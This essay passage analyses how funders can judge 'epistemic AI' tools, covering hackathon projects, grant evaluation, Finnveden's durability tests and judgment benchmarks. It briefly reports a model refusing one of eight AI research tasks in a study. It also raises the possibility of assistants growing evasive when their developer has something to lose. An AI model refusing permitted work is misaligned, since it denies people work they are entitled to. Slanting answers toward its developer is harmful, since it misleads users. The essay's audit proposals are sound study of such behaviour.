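The table shows what each builder left for others to use. The last column is again a judgment about the task, based on what an assistant could do if given the right files and instructions.

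| Project | Purpose | Available after the event | Does a general assistant do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symphronesis (winner) | Marks passages that commenters dispute on the forum LessWrong | Code | Partly |
| Detecting Fraudulent Research (winner) | Finds errors that might justify retracting a paper | Code, online demo | Partly |
| Squaretable (winner) | Scores options using weighted factors | Recording | Yes |
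| Question Generator | Turns a news page into forecasting questions | Recording | Yes |
| Manifund Eval | Screens projects that want funding | Online demo | Partly |
| Artificial Collective Intelligence | Simulates people who propose and vote on statements | Online demo | Partly |
| Thought Logger and Cyborg Extension | Suggests predictions based on a user's typing | Recording, tools on request | Partly |
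| Double-cruxes | Finds the points on which newspaper debates turn | Slides | Yes |
| Non-sycophantic GPT-4.5 | Makes a model argue back | Prompt | Yes |

Five of the nine projects left code, a demo or a prompt that outsiders could try. The organizers' account includes no user figures, and there seems to be no public follow-up on which projects still work as of December 2026. One project was a prompt for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from developers, but people can still paste the prompt into another model.

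Most of the projects marked "partly" need something an assistant doesn't have by default, such as a link to one website, a user's keystrokes or a way to check thousands of papers. These needs were a reason to build a tool, but not necessarily enough to attract users.

At the opening, Elicit's Andreas Stuhlmüller told the builders that AI had made prototypes much cheaper and that the harder problem was finding evidence that a tool improved people's thinking. The organizer Austin Chen praised the fraud detection team for trying its tool on about 100 papers instead of showing one or two good examples. That is a start, but testing the tool's accuracy doesn't show whether readers would make better decisions. Chen also doubted the quality of Manifund Eval's scores and had the impression that Squaretable's builder wasn't very pleased with its results.

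Manifund acknowledged that the hackathon's projects had no clear route to regular use, a common problem for hackathons. It had also hoped to find more people outside its own circle, but two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, so the event probably did less for recruiting than you would expect from its attendance. But it was cheap, and one useful collaboration could have justified the prize money.

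Whether any of these projects is still running doesn't settle whether it was worthwhile. An online demo can stay up for years without visitors because hosting it costs almost nothing, while a closed project may have trained someone who went on to better work, or given another team a design. Artificial Collective Intelligence, for instance, used simulated voters about a year before X described training its AI note writer with simulated raters. Nothing public connects the two, and the idea is obvious enough that X could easily have thought of it alone. But if there was a connection, checking only whether the demo still loads would miss it.

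The same problem occurs on a larger scale with Ought, because someone who surveyed only its research lab might count it as closed and miss Elicit.

### Why outsiders can't check the results

None of these funders appears to have published an estimate of an epistemic AI grant's counterfactual impact. The most detailed public argument about results concerns forecasting. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold argued in 2026 that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. That figure includes human forecasting and investments in platforms as well as AI. The author contrasts this record with charities that can show they got hens out of cages or reduced deaths from malaria.

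Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that much of the impact is confidential. The institute has informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior American security officials, but can't share many details. Its reports also appear in widely read publications, so people notice them, but this doesn't show that they changed anyone's decisions.

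The most useful example in the reply involves Coefficient Giving, the institute's main funder. Forecasters in a tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving then asked for proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says he was told that the tournament had played a role, and the public call for proposals cites it. This example is more informative than a citation count because it identifies a decision and explains how the research could have affected it. But Coefficient Giving already funded work on AI and might have issued the same call a few months later without the tournament.

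A reader similarly objected that the AI companies would probably have behaved the same without the institute. The reader also worried that its advice could have made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters in the tournament had given AI only a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That makes harm from the advice less likely, but it doesn't show that the institute changed what the companies did.

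Rosenberg explains in the discussion under the original post that the institute has given its case studies mainly to its funders and let them judge the value. So evaluations may exist that outsiders can't check. He also says that most attempts to evaluate think tanks and similar research have disappointed him, and that he wants the institute to do better.

Another participant in the discussion, connected with a platform for social science predictions, suggested pooling private cases and estimating how much spending the forecasts influenced. Suppose an agency spends $1 billion a year, uses forecasts for 2 percent of it, and redirects 5 percent of that portion because of them. If the redirected $1 million does 20 percent more good, the gain is worth $200,000. The critic rightly distrusts estimates that multiply small percentages by large budgets, because a small error in any percentage changes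 the result a lot. An agency could replace at least the first percentage, the share of spending that uses forecasts, with a figure from its own accounts.

Based on the earlier estimates of hours saved, Open Philanthropy's $3.12 million in grants to Ought paid for each extra hour saved at a cost of roughly 47 cents to $22, if the grants get credit for everything Elicit added up to August 2025. Including the $31 million that Elicit raised from investors brings the cost to roughly $5 to $235 per hour, although the company had not necessarily spent all of that money by then. A donor may reasonably leave out the investors' money, but then shouldn't claim credit for all of the hours. These figures don't measure whether Elicit made advanced AI safer, which was the reason for the grants.

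### Following the applicants who were turned down

Coefficient Giving may already be able to run a better study. After applications closed, it decided to fund fewer projects, so some proposals that would have won under the original budget may have missed out. If the cut had nothing to do with the quality of the proposals, these applicants would make a good comparison group for the winners ranked just above them. Howell used a similar method to study energy grants.

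After a year, an independent evaluator could ask both groups whether they built the tool, who paid for it, how many people used it in the past month, and whether another team released something equally good. If 40 percent of the unfunded applicants built much the same tool on time with other money, that would suggest a substitution share, *d*, of around 0.4. A tool that appeared later or was worse should count for less.

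The sample would be small, because the original $9 million or so would have paid for about 18 grants at $500,000 each. Cosmos and FIRE have a larger group. They funded 51 builders in their first two rounds and had hundreds of applicants in the first round alone. Suppose a study compared those 51 with 51 applicants who narrowly missed out, and found that 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second still had a working project. The difference of 30 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so a study of this size could detect a large effect but not a modest one.

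People whose projects failed may also be less willing to answer. Funders could reduce that problem by asking applicants up front to agree to a short follow-up survey and paying them for their time. At $100 per person, surveying 102 people would cost about $10,000, the same as the hackathon's prizes.

The survey should ask users as well as builders. Users who have just finished a task can say what they would have done without the tool, and a researcher can then have a few of them try that alternative, because people may praise a free tool without knowing that the assistant they already pay for does the same job. For the fellowship, it would also help to ask where the fellows and the unsuccessful finalists now work. If more fellows than finalists are still building epistemic tools two years later, the program may have added something even if all the fellows' original websites have closed.

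## Choosing work that better general models will not make obsolete

A follow-up survey can show which past projects lasted, but a funder has to guess which new ones will. In his August 2024 Forethought essay, Lukas Finnveden expected much of the work that improves epistemic AI in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. To last longer, he suggested, a project should tackle a problem that more computing power won't solve by default and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to solve.

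### Two tests from 2024

The first test comes from the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in a 2019 essay. Sutton observed that AI researchers repeatedly built their knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later did better. In chess, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves.

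Scaffolds often contain the same kind of knowledge. Someone who tells a model to look up how often similar events have happened, and then to list reasons for and against, is writing down how a good human forecaster works. Finnveden expects later forecasting systems to have no such fixed sequence. One model could write questions about the next day's news, another could forecast the answers, and a third could score the forecasts against the next day's newspaper. This would produce enough data to train good forecasting habits into the forecasting model without anyone spelling them out.

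The second test rules out work that developers are already paying for. Better agents for long tasks and better ways to train models on synthetic data (text that other models wrote) would help forecasting a great deal. Both make good use of computing power, so they pass the first test, but a small nonprofit would add almost nothing to what the large companies spend on them. Handwritten rules for a subject with no paying customers fail the first test instead. No company will compete with them, but a better model will probably make them unnecessary.

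Finnveden thought that automatically writing and resolving forecasting questions would pass both tests, because more computing power produces more questions. He also recommended research on past-casting, or testing a model on past events it hasn't learned about. Past-casting requires reliable dates for documents. Labeling a revised article as old is the worse error, because the article may reveal the answer, while labeling an old article as new only deprives the model of a source.

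Another of his examples was experiments on which arguments and ways of working with AI lead people towards the truth. Researchers could train a model only on old data and test it later, but they can't make people forget the past few years, so these experiments have to run in real time. That is a reason to start them soon.

He thought tools that find medical trials and combine their results were too narrow, whether or not better general models would make them obsolete. Such a tool could work perfectly and still do little for the decisions he cares about most.

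The tests have been more reliable for data than for software. In 2024 Finnveden worried that models weren't quite good enough to write forecasting questions. Within a year, someone at the Manifund hackathon had built a question generator in a day. It passed both tests but quickly became obsolete, because a general assistant can now do the same job. But any forecasts that people recorded in 2025 are still useful, because nobody can go back and ask people what they expected then.

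### What becomes scarce when building is cheap

Forethought updated this advice in April 2026. It thought model quality had been the main limit on epistemic tools two years earlier. It expects that once AI does most of the development, the scarce inputs will be computing power, adoption and trust, and ground truth (a way to tell whether an answer is right).

The premise looks sound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI may have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

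Automated development needs computing power to run the AI researchers and their experiments, and perhaps to train specialized models. Frontier developers already have the chips, pay cost instead of list price and can use models they haven't released. An outside project can't match that, but it can try to persuade a government or a large foundation to buy computing for a public purpose, and advise the funder on which tools to build. This work is closer to lobbying than engineering, and few existing epistemic AI teams were set up for it.

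Trust takes time to build, however fast the software improves. Forethought therefore favors getting some tools into use early, even if they aren't very good yet, so that people get used to them and report problems. The case is strongest for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one has required editorial judgment and subject knowledge, which responsible organizations tend to have more of. Once AI supplies most of that judgment and knowledge, anyone who can pay for the computing, including people with a political agenda, can build a convincing tool.

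The third input, ground truth, is probably the best niche for a small organization. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a philosophical explanation may satisfy readers without making anything clearer. Developers can pay people to judge such explanations, but those judgments don't get cheaper when AI writes the code. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to build and needs $100,000 worth of expert judgments. If AI cuts the building cost to $50,000, the judgments rise from 9 percent of the total to 67 percent. A nonprofit can afford $100,000, and many builders could use the results.

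Producing good judgments takes skill. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers compared research proposals written by a model. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53 percent before the discussions, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, it was 68 percent for judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised agreement to 77 percent, but left just 92 pairs.

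### Where answers are hard to check

AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers software can check. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a task is easy to train on when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions within seconds, with little noise and on a graded scale. Forecasting meets only some of these conditions. The outcome is objective, but it may take months to arrive, and one surprising result doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

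Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds a second reason in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. A reliable check helps the developer train the model and also helps the model while it works. The model can write a set of tests, run its program, fix what fails and continue for days. A bad decision usually wastes only some time, because a later test exposes it.

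Greenblatt sorts tasks into those a model can check while working, those a developer can check in training but the model can't check after deployment, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Models' performance seems to drop much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. Forecasting belongs in the second group, since a developer can train a model on resolved questions but the model can't look up next year's election result. Most planning and strategy belongs in the third.

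Greenblatt's own trials partly fit this pattern. On two large software projects, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. But that task was also easy to check, and he attributes the weaker result mostly to a shortage of good ideas. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested another factor, that large software projects are easy to divide among workers who know little about the whole. If so, AI will lag on strategy even with good checks, because strategy requires someone to understand how the parts fit together.

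Elicit's *Planning is unsolved* (May 2026) uses this lag to argue for outside tools. A drug company planning a mid-stage trial can get some useful ideas by discussing the design with Claude, but it seldom feels that it has fully understood the problem. Models are learning to plan so that they can finish long tasks of their own, and Elicit doubts that this will automatically make them good at helping people plan.

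Elicit proposes two kinds of tool. One would simulate many ways a trial could unfold, varying enrollment, dropout and competitors' results, then have a second model look for weaknesses in the plan. The other would check how a model arrived at its plan, including whether it considered the relevant evidence. Elicit argues that a plan should come from a good process and not just look promising, especially if models will soon write plans that look good to people.

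This is a vendor's argument, and the post ends by inviting readers to apply for a job or sign up as customers. It doesn't compare Elicit's planning tools with a plain model. Elicit does answer the bitter lesson well by arguing that a reliable checker becomes more useful as computing power grows, because models can optimize against it. But frontier developers want reliable checkers for the same reason. Planning tools may therefore pass Finnveden's first test but fail his second.

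Without checks, it is also hard to know whether the outside tool is any good. Elicit told its investors that organizations like to buy things with clear, measurable benefits, which hard-to-verify work rarely has. Philanthropic funders could likewise spend years supporting a planning tool that its users praise but that helps nobody.

*9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* also points out that "hard to verify" covers different problems. One commenter there expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. Testing a drug in a trial is expensive but produces a result, whereas nobody may ever know whether a treaty prevented a war. If a team claims that better general models won't make its project obsolete because the work is hard to verify, it should say which kind of difficulty it means.

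### Progress on work that resists scoring

Several groups tested judgment in 2026, and their results support only part of the argument. In November METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests of frontier models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR, but that is still a lot of progress for one year.

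In TASTE, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for researchers. Most models did about as well as chance. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The benchmark measures agreement with the experts, not whether the experts were right, since nobody carried out both proposals to see which worked.

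*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much better AI performance on a narrower skill. A model chose experiments and interpreted their results, while a separate coding agent ran them. On seven AI research tasks (it refused an eighth), Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human experts to reach the same scores, though the uncertainty is large. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, so the results are weak evidence about strategy.

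Two studies of research ideas found almost opposite weaknesses in models, so judgment probably isn't a single ability that lags equally everywhere. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human research communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This second study measures resemblance more than quality, because a proposal can differ from the next year's papers and still be good.

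Planning and strategy do seem to lag, but a project shouldn't count on the gap lasting. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that a task may look unverifiable partly because of what current models are bad at. A tool that is useful only because models plan badly can become obsolete when models improve, just as a forecasting scaffold can. Its builders will get less warning, because nobody measures the gap in planning very precisely.

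### Six candidates compared

The table shows how six kinds of work fare on both of Finnveden's tests and what scarce input each kind could supply. The verdicts are judgments about how long the work would stay useful.

| Work | Will more computing power do it? | Do companies have strong reasons to do it? | Scarce input it supplies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature-review scaffold | Mostly | Yes | Little | Poor |
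| Forecasting scaffold | Mostly | Yes | Little | Poor |
| Store of dated forecasting questions | Only in part | Partly | Ground truth | Good if it includes old evidence and forecasts |
| Independent audits of assistants' truthfulness | No | Not to publish bad results | Trust, ground truth | Best of the six |
| Records of where claims come from | Only if evidence survives | Partly | Ground truth, some trust | Good as a shared archive |
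| Trusted service to a government body | No | Yes | Adoption, trust | Good if officials use it |

Models have already improved enough to do much of what a literature-review scaffold does, and every large developer sells a similar tool. Licenses to search paywalled papers and tested records of each step are the parts most likely to stay useful, so a proposal with neither is hard to justify for longer than a year.

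Anyone can measure whether a forecasting scaffold works, which is an advantage, but developers can use the same measurements to train their models. People who want to win bets will also pay for accuracy without a grant. Good scaffolds have led plain models by six to twelve months, which is a reasonable guide to the lead a grant would buy.

An archive of forecasting questions is of little use if it contains only questions, because a model can write thousands more. It should also keep the web pages available on the day each question was asked, the forecasts people made, and their reasons. Forethought thinks that models trained with strict cutoff dates would allow much better research on forecasting methods, and researchers would need such an archive to test them. Developers might build private versions, but they have little reason to collect forecasts from people who disagree with them or to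 share the results with competitors.

Audits of truthfulness are the best choice because a developer can't make an audit of itself independent by spending more. More computing power even helps auditors, who can use one company's model to question another's. Finnveden suggests asking an assistant pairs of questions that differ mainly in whether the developer has a commercial or political interest in the answer. It is a warning sign if the assistant becomes evasive or changes its sources only when its developer has something to lose.

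He also suggests testing whether people know more or less about a subject after discussing it with an assistant. If 500 people who had done so and 500 who hadn't each answered one question, the difference between the groups' scores would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Asking each person several questions would reduce it. The main weakness of audits is low demand, because no company has to change anything in response and few readers will pay for the reports.

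AI assistants will keep getting better at citing sources, such as the public report behind a statistic, but they can't recover the name of the person who filmed a video if nobody wrote it down. Fact-checkers, journalists and archivists can record such details at the time. These records help only if other people's software can read them, so the work suits a shared standard or a public archive better than a product. If large companies adopt the standard, as several have with labels for AI-generated media, the outside project may no longer be needed, which would count as a success.

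Serving a government body is the hardest of the six to judge. Finnveden's list of good practices includes a nonpartisan agency that would use AI to inform government decisions, or review whether other agencies' AI was truth-seeking. An outside project could supply some of the tools and staff. Large developers also want government contracts, so officials would need a reason to prefer the project. Its independence could be a reason, because a ministry deciding how to regulate a developer may not want to rely on that developer's assistant alone. The project could put the same question to several companies' models and explain where their answers differed.

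It would also need people who know the officials, because the tool's independence matters only if officials use it. Elicit notes that relationships are hard to speed up with AI. In 2024 Finnveden tentatively suggested that tools should mature outside government first, because working with governments involves so much friction. Two years later the models are much better but relationships take just as long to build, so waiting is harder to defend.

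### When a short life is long enough

Both tests favor work that stays useful for a long time, but such work is worth less if the most important decisions come soon. Greenblatt put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent. On that view, an archive that becomes useful in 2030 could easily arrive too late, while a scaffold that helps a regulator for six months in 2027 might still be in time. The scaffold's builders would need some idea of when the regulator will need help, but they could plan around the date of a government consultation or a scheduled summit.

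Cheaper development also means a tool doesn't have to last as long to be worth building. In the earlier worked example, a $3 million tool whose advantage fades within a month would add 15,000 hours at $200 each if the share lost to substitution, *d*, is 0.4. If AI cuts the tool's cost to $300,000, each hour costs $20. But competitors can build just as cheaply, and if that raises *d* to 0.9, the tool adds only 2,500 hours, at $120 each. Short-lived tools therefore make the most sense for users whom nobody else is trying to serve.

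Builders of a temporary tool can also keep the skills and data they gain from it. Finnveden notes that these skills may let them improve later models faster. Forethought suggests that people who want AI to automate a certain kind of research later could start recording researchers' internal discussions now. A team that builds a scaffold for policy analysts could also record the analysts' corrections, if they agree. When a general assistant overtakes the scaffold, the team would still have a record of what experts considered a mistake and why, which more computing power can't recreate.

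Almost any project can promise to be useful at the right moment, so a funder should ask who will use the tool, for which decision and by what date. A team that can answer all three has a good case for building a tool even if better general models will later make it obsolete.

### Working inside a frontier developer

Finnveden saw good reasons to do some of this work as an employee of a frontier developer. Employees work alongside some of the users he most wants to reach, so the tools they build are more likely to meet a real need. They can also try unreleased models, which helps them avoid spending months on something the next model will do by itself. If outside tools eventually become uncompetitive, someone inside the company will already be working on better reasoning.

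Some projects are nearly impossible outside a frontier AI company. Finnveden suggests, for example, training a model on text in chronological order and saving copies along the way, each trained only on text up to a certain date. Researchers could use those copies to test long-range forecasting methods. A nonprofit could run small trials to see whether this ordering makes a model worse. But only a developer can order the data for its largest model, and it has to commit before an expensive training run starts.

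The drawbacks come mostly from the employer's control. Forethought argues that a builder's incentives can shape a tool through thousands of small design decisions, and employees don't choose their employer's priorities. They may also have to drop this work when the company needs them on a product. A developer that wants a better forecaster would probably have hired another capable person anyway, so a new employee adds most by getting the company to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

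The work can still reach the public. Two of the three people who built TASTE work at Anthropic, and they published results showing that the company's models judged research proposals worse than people did. They share the benchmark with AI safety researchers who request it. However, an audit of Claude by an Anthropic employee wouldn't be independent, and readers would be right to discount it.

Finnveden also describes a middle course, in which an outside team asks the developers what they need and requests privileged access to their models. Such access can limit what the team may publish. When METR assessed Anthropic, it saw evidence that ordinary outsiders couldn't, but had to let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.
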